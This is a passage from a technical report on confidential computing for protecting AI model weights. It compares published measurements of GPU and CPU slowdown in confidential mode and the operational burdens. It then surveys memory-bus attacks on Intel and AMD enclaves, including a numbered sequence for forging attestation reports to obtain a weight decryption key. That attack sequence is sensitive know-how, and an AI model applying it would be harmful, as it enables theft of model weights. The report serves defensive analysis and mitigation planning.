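Phala's estimate of about 1 percent remaining overhead compares two servers that both have the setting off, but a normal server would leave it on and run faster. If the 554 tokens per second gained by turning the setting off are 57 percent of the gap, normal throughput was about 4,520 tokens per second. The confidential server was therefore about 21 percent slower than normal at first and about 9 percent slower after the change. An operator would need 10 percent more GPUs to match normal throughput.

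Asad and Grunseid also measured a low overhead of 1.7 to 2.8 percent for Nemotron-3-Super-120B on one B200 without the patches. The model's design requires the scheduler to wait for each step in either mode, so confidential mode had no overlap to remove. The result is a fair estimate for this model, but operators can't get the same low overhead for other models by turning overlap off, because they would also lose its benefit.

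Speculative decoding is another optimisation that can work badly in confidential mode. The server guesses several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them all at once. This normally saves time, but it requires more exchanges between the processor and the GPU. Verma and Drean report that it raised the single-GPU overhead on Blackwell from 21–26 percent to about 70 percent. Speculative decoding may still be faster than decoding without guesses, but it saves much less time than usual.

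### Studies of the H100

The first widely cited figures are from Phala's *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024). The team tested an H100 and an H200 with an early version of vLLM and concluded that the overhead stayed below 7 percent for most typical requests. With one request at a time, the overhead for Llama-3.1-8B was 6.85 percent on the H100 and 8.84 percent on the H200.

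They found no measurable loss for a compressed 70-billion-weight model on the H100. But the model produced only 2.5 tokens per second, or one about every 400 milliseconds, so a few milliseconds of added time would be hard to detect. The result supports their claim that overhead falls as the GPU's own work increases, but it doesn't show how much a well-optimised 70-billion-weight model would lose. Verma and Drean later measured a loss of 1 percent for Llama 3.3 70B on one H200, and 8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B.

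In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran Llama2 7B in a later version of vLLM on H100 servers with AMD processors, rented from Microsoft's Azure cloud. They compared a confidential server with a separate, ordinary server of a similar type and measured losses of 4.4 to 7.5 percent. The losses fell as batch size and prompt length increased.

In July 2026, Wang and colleagues at Anonym, part of Mozilla, found larger losses on one H100 in Google's cloud with Intel TDX. Mistral-7B's throughput fell 15.0 percent, from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second, and Qwen3-30B-A3B's fell 17.5 percent, from 994 to 820. When they kept a fixed number of requests in progress instead, the losses were between about 10 and 17 percent.

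In the same study, users waited 22 to 28 percent longer for the first token with confidential mode on, but most of that wait was time in a queue. Mistral-7B took 280 seconds to produce a first token even with confidential mode off. The reported speeds imply that each answer was about 1,000 tokens long, so the server could finish about 1.5 requests per second while receiving ten. The delay therefore shows how lower capacity affects an overloaded server, rather than how much confidential mode slows prefill.

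Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models may need more spare capacity in confidential mode, which seems to contradict the earlier studies. The design of Qwen3-30B-A3B could explain the difference. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about three billion of its 30 billion weights for each token, so it may do less arithmetic per token than the smaller Mistral-7B. The fixed overhead would then take up a larger share of its time.

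It is unclear why these losses are two to three times those Chrapek and colleagues found on a similar GPU. The two studies used different processors, models and loads. The scheduler could be the cause, but nobody can check this from the published results because Wang and colleagues didn't measure where the time went or name their inference software.

### Nvidia's figures and the sellers' interests

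In *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* (July 2026), Nvidia advertises 98 percent of normal performance. Its own measurements for 14 combinations of load and prompt length show throughput losses of 1.0 to 7.5 percent, with an average just under 4 percent. Only two of the 14 losses are 2 percent or less.

These results come from multiple GPUs, because Nvidia used Qwen3.5-397B, whose weights take up about 397 gigabytes at one byte each, more than one B300 can hold. Nvidia also used SGLang with the patches for confidential mode. It says the delay in sending commands often affects inference more than the slower copies do, which agrees with the independent companies' tests.

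Most of the published measurements come from companies with a commercial interest in confidential computing. These are Phala, Nvidia, Tinfoil (which sells confidential inference) and Confidential.ai (where Asad and Grunseid work). They benefit from showing that the overhead can be low, but they also published large performance losses for unpatched software. That is some reason to trust them, though such losses also make their expertise more valuable. Chrapek and colleagues are at ETH Zurich, but Intel gave them funding and hardware.

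| Study | GPU | Model and software | Throughput lost | Extra GPUs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | H100 | Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM | 6.9% | 7% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Llama2 7B, vLLM | 4.4–7.5% | 5–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | Mistral-7B, software not named | 15.0% | 18% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, software not named | 17.5% | 21% |
| Verma and Drean | B300 | Gemma 4 31B, vLLM | 11–22% | 12–28% |
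| Yin and Wang | B300 | Qwen3.6-27B, vLLM with default scheduling | About 21% | 27% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Qwen3.5-9B, vLLM | 33.5% | 50% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Qwen3-8B, unpatched SGLang | 34–39% | 52–64% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, patched SGLang | About 0%, up to 6.5% for some lengths | 0–7% |

For a single Blackwell GPU, an overhead of a few percent is realistic if the operator uses patched software and puts most commands into graphs. An operator who simply turns on confidential mode with unpatched software should expect to lose 10% to 40% of throughput. Nobody has published a test of the same models on the same machine before and after the patches.

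### Running the model on the processor alone

A model owner can also run a small model entirely on a CPU with TDX or SGX. The weights then never cross a link to another device, but the CPU has to decrypt them each time it reads them from memory.

Chrapek and colleagues tested this with Llama2 models on two Intel servers whose processors had Advanced Matrix Extensions, circuits that speed up matrix multiplication. For Llama2 7B on one processor, SGX reduced throughput by 4.8 to 6.2 percent and TDX by 5.5 to 10.7 percent, compared with running directly on the machine. An ordinary virtual machine already reduced throughput by 1.8 to 5.4 percent, so part of the TDX loss is not due to encryption. SGX was slightly faster, but the researchers found TDX much easier to use.

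When the model used both processors in a server, the overhead rose to between 12 and 24 percent with TDX and as much as 230 percent with SGX. The processors encrypt the data they exchange, but the researchers attribute much of the overhead to software that doesn't keep data in the memory closest to the processor using it. Turning on a setting that divides a single processor's memory into zones caused a similar problem, raising the overhead from about 5 percent to 42 percent, so the researchers left it off.

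The study also compared costs, using Google's prices for spare capacity. For Llama2 7B with a small batch, producing a million tokens cost up to twice as much on a confidential H100 as on a confidential CPU. The GPU was much faster, but a few short requests left most of its capacity unused. At a batch size of 128 the costs were about equal, and longer prompts also favoured the GPU. Intel's support for the study matters here because the comparison presents Intel's CPUs as an alternative to Nvidia's GPUs.

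The processor is therefore an option for a small model with few simultaneous users, but probably not for the large models whose weights are most valuable. Llama2 70B needed two processors and still exceeded the limit of 200 milliseconds per token that the researchers had set to keep up with human reading speed.

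## What protection costs across many GPUs, and in operation

The largest models don't fit on one GPU, and the GPUs that share a model must exchange results as they compute. Confidential mode slows these exchanges, as well as the commands and copies between the CPU and each GPU. It also makes a service harder to run, because servers take longer to load the weights and engineers lose some of their usual tools for finding faults.

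### Encrypted links between GPUs

On Blackwell, a GPU encrypts the data it sends to another GPU over NVLink, and the receiving GPU decrypts it. The switches in between handle only ciphertext, so an operator who tapped a link or a switch couldn't read the data. Every byte has to be encrypted, so a model whose GPUs exchange more data should slow down more.

Asad and Grunseid tested the links between four B200 GPUs. With protection on, bandwidth fell by 11 to 12 percent when the copy engines moved the data and by about 18 percent when the GPU's compute units did. A small write to another GPU took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7.

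Inference software mostly exchanges data through collective operations, in which all the GPUs take part at once. In an all-reduce, every GPU contributes a list of numbers and receives the sum of all the lists. In an all-to-all, every GPU sends different data to every other GPU. Asad and Grunseid measured a fall from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second for the all-reduce, or about 16 percent, and from 149 to 130 for the all-to-all, or about 13 percent. Both losses are larger than the 10 percent their table gives for collective operations.

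Verma and Drean attribute the delay in small writes to setup work in the GPU's firmware, though they couldn't confirm this because the firmware is closed. Encryption probably isn't the cause, because they found that confidential mode added 10 to 15 microseconds to each small exchange on B300s and nearly as much, 9 to 13, on H200s, which don't encrypt NVLink traffic.

Blackwell GPUs also lose in-switch addition in confidential mode. Normally the switch can add up the GPUs' numbers and send back the sum, which saves bandwidth and leaves the GPUs free for other work. The switch can't do this with ciphertext, so the GPUs have to exchange the data and add it themselves. Hopper's eight-GPU mode avoids this problem because it trusts the switches with unencrypted data. One of SGLang's fast kernels depended on in-switch addition, and Nvidia had to change how the kernel uses memory before it would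 run in confidential mode.

The operator still controls the switches through the Fabric Manager, a host program that divides the GPUs of a B300 server into groups of one, two, four or eight and sets up the routes between them. Yin and Wang ran two confidential virtual machines side by side on separate pairs of GPUs, and each could see only its own pair. But attestation doesn't cover the Fabric Manager or the routes it programs. A wrong route should expose only ciphertext if the link encryption works as described, so this gap probably poses little risk to the weights.

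### Splitting a model by layer, expert or request

The amount of traffic depends on how the developer splits the model. Under tensor parallelism, the GPUs perform one all-reduce after each layer's attention part and another after the rest of the layer. Each all-reduce carries results for every prompt token during prefill but only one token per request during decode, so the exchanges are much smaller in decode.

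Developers can split a mixture-of-experts model by expert instead. Each GPU holds some of the experts, and the software sends each token only to the GPUs whose experts it needs. Each GPU can also hold a full copy of the attention weights and handle its own share of the requests. The GPUs then don't need to exchange data for attention, but the copies take up extra memory.

Developers can also give each GPU a block of consecutive layers, so it only passes its results to the next GPU. Asad and Grunseid write that this has almost no overhead in confidential mode, but they give no measurements.

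In the tests, MiniMax-M2.7 ran on four GPUs, with tensor parallelism across pairs of GPUs in the attention part. Qwen3.5-397B ran on eight GPUs without tensor parallelism in attention, split only by expert and by request. Each server handled 32 requests at a time, with answers of 256 tokens. The added time in the table is calculated from the throughput figures and is how much longer 32 requests took in confidential mode.

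| Prompt length (tokens) | MiniMax, with tensor parallelism: throughput lost | Added time | Qwen, without tensor parallelism: throughput lost | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4k | 9.0% | 0.7 s | 11.1% | 1.2 s |
| 8k | 12.6% | 1.3 s | 8.3% | 1.1 s |
| 16k | 11.4% | 1.5 s | 2.2% | 0.5 s |
| 32k | 14.5% | 3.1 s | 1.9% | 0.8 s |

With tensor parallelism, the added time roughly quadrupled as prompts became eight times longer. Without it, the added time stayed at about a second or less, a small part of the 42 seconds that the longest prompts took anyway. Both results are consistent with encrypted traffic causing the slowdown, because only MiniMax had to exchange attention results for every prompt token.

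The tests differed in the model and the number of GPUs as well as the splitting method, although Asad and Grunseid write that only the splitting method differed. Their data therefore supports the opposite trends better than it supports any exact difference between the two approaches.

### MiniMax-M2.7 on four and eight GPUs

For their main result, Asad and Grunseid ran MiniMax-M2.7 with tensor parallelism across all the GPUs, using SGLang patched for confidential mode. The model has about 229 billion weights and uses six billion of them for each token. With prompts of 1,024 tokens, answers of 2,048 tokens and 32 requests at a time, confidential mode reduced throughput by about 3 percent on eight B200s (2.8 percent in one set of five runs and 3.6 percent in another) and by 1.5 percent on four.

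The four GPUs produced 94 percent as many tokens per second as the eight, or almost twice as many per GPU, so an operator would have good reason to use four for this model even without confidential mode. A larger model may not fit on four. At four bits per weight, MiniMax-M2.7 takes up about 115 gigabytes and would fit on a single B200, but a model with a trillion weights at one byte each would need at least six B200s.

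Longer answers reduced the loss on eight GPUs, from 14.4 percent with answers of 256 tokens to 10.1 percent with 512, 7.0 percent with 1,024 and 1.1 percent with 2,048. Each figure comes from a single run, and the last is probably too low, since repeated runs with the same settings gave about 3 percent. The overall drop is still much larger than the variation between runs.

Asad and Grunseid attribute most of the loss to the encrypted all-reduce in prefill. The server reads each prompt only once, so a longer answer spreads the same delay over more tokens. Their throughput figures do imply a nearly constant delay. For every 32 requests, confidential mode added about 0.8 seconds with 256-token answers and 0.7 to 0.9 seconds in the repeated runs with 2,048-token answers.

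But the delay hardly depended on the length of the prompt. Protection added about 0.6 seconds to the same 32 requests with 512-token prompts and 0.5 seconds with 4,096-token prompts. If encrypted prompt traffic caused most of the delay, prompts eight times as long should have added several seconds. With prompts of 32,768 tokens and answers of 2,048, the server lost no measurable throughput. Much of the loss with short answers may therefore come from something that happens once per request, such as the commands that start its prefill, though nobody has tested this.

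Without the patches, the losses are much larger. Verma and Drean ran Kimi K2.6, a model with about a trillion weights, in unpatched vLLM on a server with eight B300s:

| Simultaneous requests | Throughput lost, split across 4 GPUs | Throughput lost, split across 8 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 54% |
| 4 | 36% | 57% |
| 128 | 27% | 32% |

They attribute the larger loss on eight GPUs to the fixed delay on each exchange and the missing shortcut in the switch. They expect the delay to be hard to remove in software because it comes from the firmware.

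Asad and Grunseid's results suggest that software can avoid most of this delay. In a model with 60 layers, tensor parallelism requires 120 exchanges per token, so an extra ten microseconds per exchange would add 1.2 milliseconds per token. MiniMax-M2.7 took 5.8 milliseconds per token when it handled a single request, so a delay of that size would have been obvious, but the patched server was no slower in confidential mode.

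Nvidia reports losses in a similar range, 1.0 to 7.5 percent for Qwen3.5-397B, but doesn't state how many GPUs it used. It also ran the normal server without an SGLang option that can speed up exchanges between GPUs. If that option works only outside confidential mode, using it would have made the normal server faster and the loss larger.

For busy servers with unpatched software, Verma and Drean suggest planning for a loss of 25 to 30 percent on Blackwell and about 14 percent on Hopper. Wang and colleagues advise operators to measure each model at full load rather than rely on a fixed percentage. Measuring is safer because patches, answer length and how the model is split all have large effects.

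### From one server to several

Operators of large services often run prefill and decode on separate servers, because prefill needs mostly arithmetic and decode needs mostly memory bandwidth. The prefill server processes the prompt and sends the KV cache to the decode server, which generates the answer. This split works well only if the cache arrives quickly, so the network card normally reads it directly from GPU memory, a technique called GPUDirect RDMA.

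Confidential mode blocked this direct transfer in Asad and Grunseid's setup. The cache instead has to go from the first GPU to its server's main memory, across the network to the second server's main memory, and then to the second GPU. It passes through the slow encrypted bounce buffer at both ends. Asad and Grunseid expect this to make separate prefill and decode servers harder to use, but they measured neither the network transfer nor a service split this way.

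The closest measurement comes from a single server, where Yin and Wang had a B300 repeatedly restore a 1.1-gibibyte cache from main memory. Confidential mode raised the wait for the first token from 405 to 935 milliseconds, but turning off vLLM's overlapping scheduler cut it to 413 milliseconds. Most of the added delay therefore came from copies competing for the same channel, not from encrypting the data. A transfer between servers would cross two such channels as well as the network.

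Direct transfers could return if both the GPU and the network card supported TDISP. Nvidia also offers a larger protected unit, the Vera Rubin NVL72, which connects 72 GPUs in one rack and would hold models much larger than eight B200s can. Nvidia describes the Rubin platform as the first rack-scale trusted execution environment. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises performance "comparable to unencrypted models" on Rubin, but nobody seems to have published measurements of confidential inference across a rack or several servers.

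### Loading the weights

Whenever a server starts, it has to load all the weights through the encrypted connection to the GPUs. Asad and Grunseid give a speed of 3.5 gigabytes per second in confidential mode and 51.6 without it. If eight GPUs each load an eighth of a one-terabyte model at the same time, each receives 125 gigabytes, which takes about 36 seconds in confidential mode and 2.4 seconds normally.

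Elsewhere, the same paper gives the transfer speed with confidential computing as about 10 gigabytes per second, which would reduce the loading time to 12.5 seconds. Asad and Grunseid don't explain the difference. Both figures are plausible, since Verma and Drean measured between 4 and 11 gigabytes per second on a B300, depending on the transfer.

In Asad and Grunseid's tests, only about one processor core at a time encrypted data for each GPU. Using 16 threads instead of one cut the speed from 10.2 to 5.4 gigabytes per second. Yin and Wang reached 34 gigabytes per second on a B300 by running several processes, each with its own connection to the GPU.

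Inefficient loading software can delay loading far more than the connection does. GPT-OSS-120B takes up 59 gibibytes, and vLLM's default loader needed 287 seconds to put it on a B300, or about 0.2 gigabytes per second. Yin and Wang's loader, which opens eight connections in advance and uses them in parallel, took 8.4 seconds. Confidential mode was on in both tests, so the 34-fold slowdown they report compares the two loaders and doesn't measure how much protection slows loading. At the default loader's speed, a terabyte spread over eight GPUs would take more than nine minutes to load.

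A full start takes even longer, because the server also has to boot, pass attestation, and fetch and decrypt the weight file. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure booting or attestation.

### Swapping models and caches

A server that runs the same model for weeks rarely has to load it, but loading matters more when several models take turns on one GPU. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on an H100, using three models with seven or eight billion weights each and sending requests for all three during 20-minute runs. The GPU held one model at a time, so the server had to collect requests for each model and decide when to swap.

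Throughput was 45 to 70 percent higher without confidential mode, so an operator would need 45 to 70 percent more GPUs to match it in confidential mode. With a 40-second deadline, the server answered 50 percent of requests on time in confidential mode and 70 percent without it. With an 80-second deadline, it answered more than 90 percent on time in both cases. Once loaded, a model ran at the same speed in both modes, so almost all the loss came from slower loading.

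Martínez Ibarra and colleagues attribute the slow loading to encryption and decryption. Yin and Wang's later results suggest that better loading software could recover part of the loss. The test represents a service with many small models and users who can tolerate delays. A developer whose servers all run one large model would notice slow loading mainly after a failure or an update, or when adding servers to meet a surge in demand.

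Operators may also move KV caches to main memory to make room on the GPU, and copy them back when a user continues a conversation. In confidential mode, this is worthwhile only for caches that are likely to be needed again. On an RTX Pro 6000, Yin and Wang set vLLM to copy to main memory only the parts of the cache that had come up at least twice. This reduced the data copied out of the GPU from 2.3 gibibytes to 2.3 megabytes and the wait for the first token from 1,615 to 544 milliseconds. Confidential mode leaves nearly as much room for caches as before, since it reserves only 700 megabytes of a B200's memory.

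### Finding faults without the usual tools

Confidential mode disables most GPU profiling. Nsight Systems, Nvidia's profiler, still runs but can't trace the GPU's work. The standard GPU timers are unreliable and can return negative times. Engineers can still trace programs on the CPU, time whole requests and read a general clock on the GPU.

To time individual commands, Asad and Grunseid had to put the GPU in debug mode, which slowed it down. A sound key-release policy rejects debug mode, so engineers can't time commands this way on a server that holds the real weights. They have to reproduce a performance problem on a test server with dummy weights, which may be difficult if the problem appears only under real traffic.

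The readings that remain can be misleading. After some tests, Asad and Grunseid's GPUs ran slowly while showing full utilisation, and only a reboot fixed the fault. Before the two researchers understood the cause, they measured a 16 percent loss for a workload that actually loses 2 percent.

Confidential mode can increase the energy used per token even when it lowers the GPU's power draw. Asad and Grunseid conclude that it doesn't increase energy use, because the GPU draws less power while it waits, but an unpatched server also produces fewer tokens in that time. In their SGLang test with Qwen3-8B and 64 requests, power fell by 21 percent and throughput by 39 percent, so each token took about 29 percent more GPU energy. With well-configured software, the energy per token was almost unchanged.

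Faults are also harder to trace, because the operator can inspect only the host and the model owner can inspect only the virtual machine. In Yin and Wang's tests, outdated settings in the host's Fabric Manager appeared inside the virtual machine as a memory error, which gave little indication of the cause. A related bug prevented them from testing a model on eight GPUs before they had to return the hardware.

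Engineers often send a copy of a crashed program's memory to the software's maker, but here that copy could contain the weights. They have to rely on logs instead, which may be incomplete. In Nvidia's reference architecture for running proprietary models on a customer's premises, the customer decides what operational data the system may log or keep, so the model owner may have to diagnose a fault using only what the customer is willing to share.

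### Updates and outside services

Having to approve every software update is especially burdensome in confidential mode because the best speeds depend on very recent changes. Nvidia's test used SGLang with proposed changes to both SGLang and a supporting library. Asad and Grunseid used a special branch of SGLang and wrote that standard releases didn't yet include the most important fix.

An operator who wants the same speeds has to build this modified software, and the model owner has to audit the changes and approve the result. Both have to repeat the work for later versions. Waiting for a standard release to include the changes would save effort, but the operator would need more GPUs in the meantime.

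Each update also requires restarting the servers and reloading the weights. The operator can restart a few servers at a time, but needs spare capacity while they are offline. The operator should measure the speed again afterwards, because a new version may turn on a setting that works badly in confidential mode.

Nobody seems to have published how much staff time this work takes. It requires engineers who can tune GPU software without the usual profiler and reviewers who can judge whether a change might leak the weights. A large developer can spread the cost of this staff over thousands of GPUs, but a company with only a few servers may spend more on staff than on the extra GPUs.

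The servers also depend on attestation services when they start. According to Nvidia, attestation is typically a one-time step at startup and doesn't delay individual requests. If the service fails, servers that are already running can continue, but new or restarted ones can't get the key to the weights. The worst case would be a power cut, after which every server would need attestation at once. Model owners can reduce their dependence on Nvidia's or Intel's online service by running their own verifier, but they still need the manufacturers' current lists of approved and revoked firmware.

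Fast recovery also conflicts with Pattern Labs and Anthropic's advice to keep the key management service offline except when a server needs to load the model. If a server crashes at night while the service is offline, someone has to bring the service back online before the server can load the weights. An owner who wants servers to restart automatically has to keep the service reachable at all times, which gives a thief with a stolen account more time to use the service.

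## Attacks by someone with physical access to the server

Confidential computing is meant to hide the weights from the operator, but the operator holds the server and can open its case. The memory modules sit in sockets, and a device placed between a module and its socket can record the data that passes through. The processor encrypts main memory partly for this reason. Since autumn 2025, researchers have used cheap devices of this kind to get around the encryption on Intel and AMD servers. The main danger to weights is that an attacker can steal the key that signs a server's attestation reports and use it to obtain the key that decrypts the weights.

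### Same data, same ciphertext

Server processors encrypt each 16-byte block of memory using a secret key and the block's physical address, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext under a given key. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) calls this deterministic encryption a major root cause of the attacks.

Someone who watches one address can tell when an earlier value returns, even without knowing the value, because its ciphertext repeats. If they also know which values the program writes there, they can build a dictionary that matches each ciphertext to its value. The dictionary works only when there are few possible values.

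Digital signatures are a good target because common signing software looks up values in a small table. To sign, the software multiplies a point on an elliptic curve by a secret number. It saves time by first calculating a table of the point's multiples, then looking up the entry for each group of a few bits in the secret number. An attacker who recorded the ciphertexts while the software filled the table can recognise each entry it uses later, which reveals the secret number and then the signing key. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2026) reports that a single signature was enough to recover an Intel attestation key.

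Intel's older PC processors resisted this kind of attack because they encrypted data differently on every write. Chuang and colleagues call the server version a step back, although it can protect far more memory.

### Four attacks on server memory

Attacks on the memory bus, the wires between the processor and the memory modules, are older than these devices. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2020), Lee, Jung and colleagues recorded the memory addresses a program used, which the processor doesn't encrypt, and inferred information from the pattern. Chuang and colleagues estimate that the equipment used in earlier work cost about $170,000, and they built their own from second-hand parts for less than $1,000.

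| Attack | Memory | Processors | Cost of device | Access needed | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Third-generation Intel Xeon, AMD servers | Under €50 | Limited access to the motherboard | Read and write access to memory protected by SGX |
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Third-generation Intel Xeon | Under $1,000 | Memory socket and control of the host | SGX attestation key |
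| TEE.fail (October 2025) | DDR5 | Fifth-generation Intel Xeon, AMD Zen 5 | Under $1,000 | Memory socket and control of the operating system | Intel attestation keys, signing keys from an AMD confidential virtual machine |
| DDRop (September 2026) | DDR5 | Intel with TDX or SGX, AMD with SEV-SNP | Under $200 | Brief access to the memory socket and control of the host | Control of TDX virtual machines and forged TDX reports, less on AMD |

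WireTap and TEE.fail are passive attacks, in which the device only records traffic. The WireTap team, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, extracted an attestation key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media. With TEE.fail, largely the same team extended the method to DDR5, the memory used in current servers. Intel's notice *TEE.fail* (2025) lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and the newer Xeon 6 as affected.

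Battering RAM is an active attack in which the device makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so an attacker can reach protected data through an address that the processor doesn't protect. The same researchers published a similar attack, BadRAM, in 2024. Intel and AMD responded with software fixes, but KU Leuven, the university where part of the team works, says the underlying hardware remained exposed.

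DDR5 made this trick impractical, but *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes another. A device discards selected writes to memory without the processor detecting it, leaving the old data in place. The processor decrypts that data normally because the memory encryption has no freshness check to tell whether data is current. The attack doesn't need a bug in the virtual machine's software.

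### From an attestation key to the weights

TEE.fail is especially serious because SGX and TDX depend on the same Intel program for attestation. This program holds a key that Intel has certified for the machine and uses it to approve the keys that sign reports. Chuang and colleagues extracted the certified key and used it to approve a signing key of their own, so they could sign a report for any software on any computer. The machines they attacked had the status "UpToDate", so a model owner who requires current firmware would still have accepted the reports.

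An operator could use such a key to steal weights as follows:

1. It extracts the attestation key from an Intel server, which doesn't have to be the one that runs the model.
2. On an unprotected computer, it generates a key pair and writes a report that lists the approved software and contains its own public key.
3. It signs the report and sends it to the model owner's verifier, which finds a valid signature and the expected measurements.
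4. The KMS encrypts the data key with the operator's public key and sends it.
5. The operator decrypts the weight file, which it already has because it handles the storage.

The verifier would also check for a report from a GPU in confidential mode. Chuang and colleagues used one from a GPU in a different computer. The approved driver should prevent this by accepting only the GPU it is connected to, but an attacker can forge a processor report that falsely shows this driver running.

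Chuang and colleagues tested the method on applications built with Phala's dstack, a toolkit for running containers in TDX. Two of them, a notebook server and an interface for a language model, passed Nvidia's attestation while running without any TEE. They also extracted configuration secrets from BuilderNet, a blockchain system that relies on TDX. They didn't steal a developer's weights, but a KMS that relies on the same attestation reports could be fooled in the same way.

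The theft requires very little data to leave the protected server, so limiting outgoing traffic wouldn't stop it. A careful owner might notice the extra key release by comparing the KMS's log with a list of the servers they had started, but only after it had happened.

An attacker can also try to extract a key from the TEE instead of forging a report. Secret is a blockchain network whose machines share a master key. Chuang and colleagues extracted one machine's private key from its enclave and used it to obtain the master key. An inference server also uses a private key to receive the data key, so it may be vulnerable to a similar attack, depending on the encryption method and how often the server uses the private key.

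TEE.fail did not report extracting AMD's attestation keys. According to Sakurai, Intel's SGX and TDX keep theirs in main memory, where a device on the memory bus can observe their use. On AMD's Zen 5, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a common encryption library, inside a confidential virtual machine. The feature AMD had added to hide ciphertext from the hypervisor doesn't hide it on the bus. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) also describes a software attack on the secret behind AMD's attestation in older chips. If the owner's policy accepts servers from both Intel and AMD, an attacker can choose whichever company's attestation is easier to forge.

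### Weights in GPU memory

None of these attacks read weights out of a GPU. The devices need a memory socket, which the H100's sealed memory doesn't have. In the TEE.fail demonstrations, the workloads ran without the GPU's protection. A GPU can also leak information through electromagnetic emissions.

The passive attacks probably can't copy weights from the processor's main memory either, although the weights pass through it during loading. Sixteen bytes hold eight two-byte weights, which have far too many possible combinations of values for a dictionary, and the attacker would need a separate dictionary for each address.

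Active attacks are more dangerous. Intel says Battering RAM gives arbitrary read and write access to memory protected by SGX, so it could expose a small model that runs on the processor alone. With DDRop, De Meulemeester and colleagues put a TDX virtual machine into debug mode. An attacker with full control of the virtual machine also controls its GPU and could probably have the GPU send back the weights, although the attacks they describe don't extend to the GPU. Refusing the key to any server in debug mode may not help against DDRop, because De Meulemeester and colleagues also forged the attestation report.

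### Intel's and AMD's replies

Intel and AMD regard all four attacks as outside their threat models. Intel says its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against physical attackers and no protection against changed or replayed data. It did not plan to give WireTap or Battering RAM a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigations for TEE.fail. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that both companies said DDRop was outside their threat models.

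Neither Intel nor AMD promised protection against a device on the memory bus, and both held this position before the attacks. Intel points to a paper from 2021, and AMD to the technical paper that introduced SEV-SNP. Many customers nevertheless use the technology as if the companies had promised this protection. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), physical access is exactly the threat enclaves are supposed to address. The Confidential Computing Consortium also counts a platform's owner among the potential attackers, and the owner can normally open the machine.

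In practice, TDX and SEV-SNP protect against the operator's software and rely on somebody else to protect the hardware. This is more of a problem because the model owner can't tell where the hardware is. Flashbots, which develops blockchain software and runs services on TDX, points out in *Mind the Gap* that an attestation report looks the same whether the server is in a large data centre or a garage.

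### Guards and cameras

The guards, cameras and locked racks in data centres make it harder to install a device unnoticed, but how much they help depends on who the attacker is.

These controls are a serious obstacle for a dishonest employee of a cloud provider. TEE.fail requires both control of the operating system and physical access to the memory, and a large provider can assign these to different people. The employee would have to install the device on camera or work with a colleague. However, installation may take only a few minutes, and technicians have ordinary reasons to open servers. The Hacker News (2025) adds that an attacker could install the WireTap device through the supply chain, before the server is delivered.

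The guards protect only the servers in their building. If the model owner accepts any genuine Intel processor, the employee can attack a server at home and use that server's key to forge an attestation report. They would still need the encrypted weights and a connection to the KMS, but an administrator may have both without entering the data centre.

A provider's guards don't protect the model owner if the company itself is the attacker. The owner has to rely on the provider's reputation, contracts and outside audits. Flashbots considers this enough for most users, who can go to court if the provider breaks its promises. It is less reassuring for model weights, because a court can award damages but can't ensure that every stolen copy is deleted.

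A customer that runs the model on its own premises is in the best position to attack. It controls the building, the cameras and the host software, and can take as long as it needs. The model owner also expects the model to run on that server, so a check of the server's identity would succeed. A company can easily afford the equipment at these prices, although the attack still takes considerable skill. Confidential computing without separate physical protection is therefore weak against a customer determined to copy the model.

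A state can recruit employees or intercept shipments. If the data centre is on its territory, it may also be able to order the provider to cooperate. It could fund attacks on the GPU's sealed package that no hobbyist would try. Guards will delay a foreign intelligence service, but not a government that can legally order them to leave. RAND asks for physical protection as well as confidential computing against this class of attacker.

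### Accepting only known machines

The most practical remedy is to release the key only to particular processors. Each processor has a unique identifier that appears in the attestation report or the manufacturer's certificates. A model owner that knows which servers it will use can list their processors' identifiers in the key-release policy. Otherwise, it can rely on a cloud provider or another organisation to vouch for the processors.

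| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Processors | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | Cloud provider registered with AMD | AMD | Provider has to request a key from AMD for each machine |
| Intel's POE | Owner of the machine | Intel | Keeping an inventory of processors |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | Intel, AMD and Arm | Issuing certificates, plus about 5 to 8 milliseconds per operation |
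| DCEA | Cloud provider, through a security chip or its virtual version | Intel so far | Access to the chip, plus about 300 to 550 milliseconds per report |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations, by majority vote | Any with a unique identifier | Physical visits or other proof of location |

Sakurai, who developed TEE Anchor at the Japanese company Acompany, presents its speed as an advantage over DCEA. When protecting weights, the difference is small compared with the time it takes to load the model. Keeping the list current is a larger burden. A server can't load its model if a technician replaces its processor and nobody adds the new one to the list. If a server that has been sold stays on the list, its buyer may be able to obtain the key.

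A list of approved machines blocks keys stolen from machines outside it. The manufacturer's certificate ties each key to one processor, so a thief who extracts a key from a server at home can forge reports only in that server's name. To forge a report from a listed machine, the attacker would have to break into one, which means getting past guards and cameras. But a key stolen from a listed machine works on any computer until somebody revokes it. Sakurai notes that an organisation can revoke its own certificate faster than it can report the theft to the manufacturer and wait for a response.

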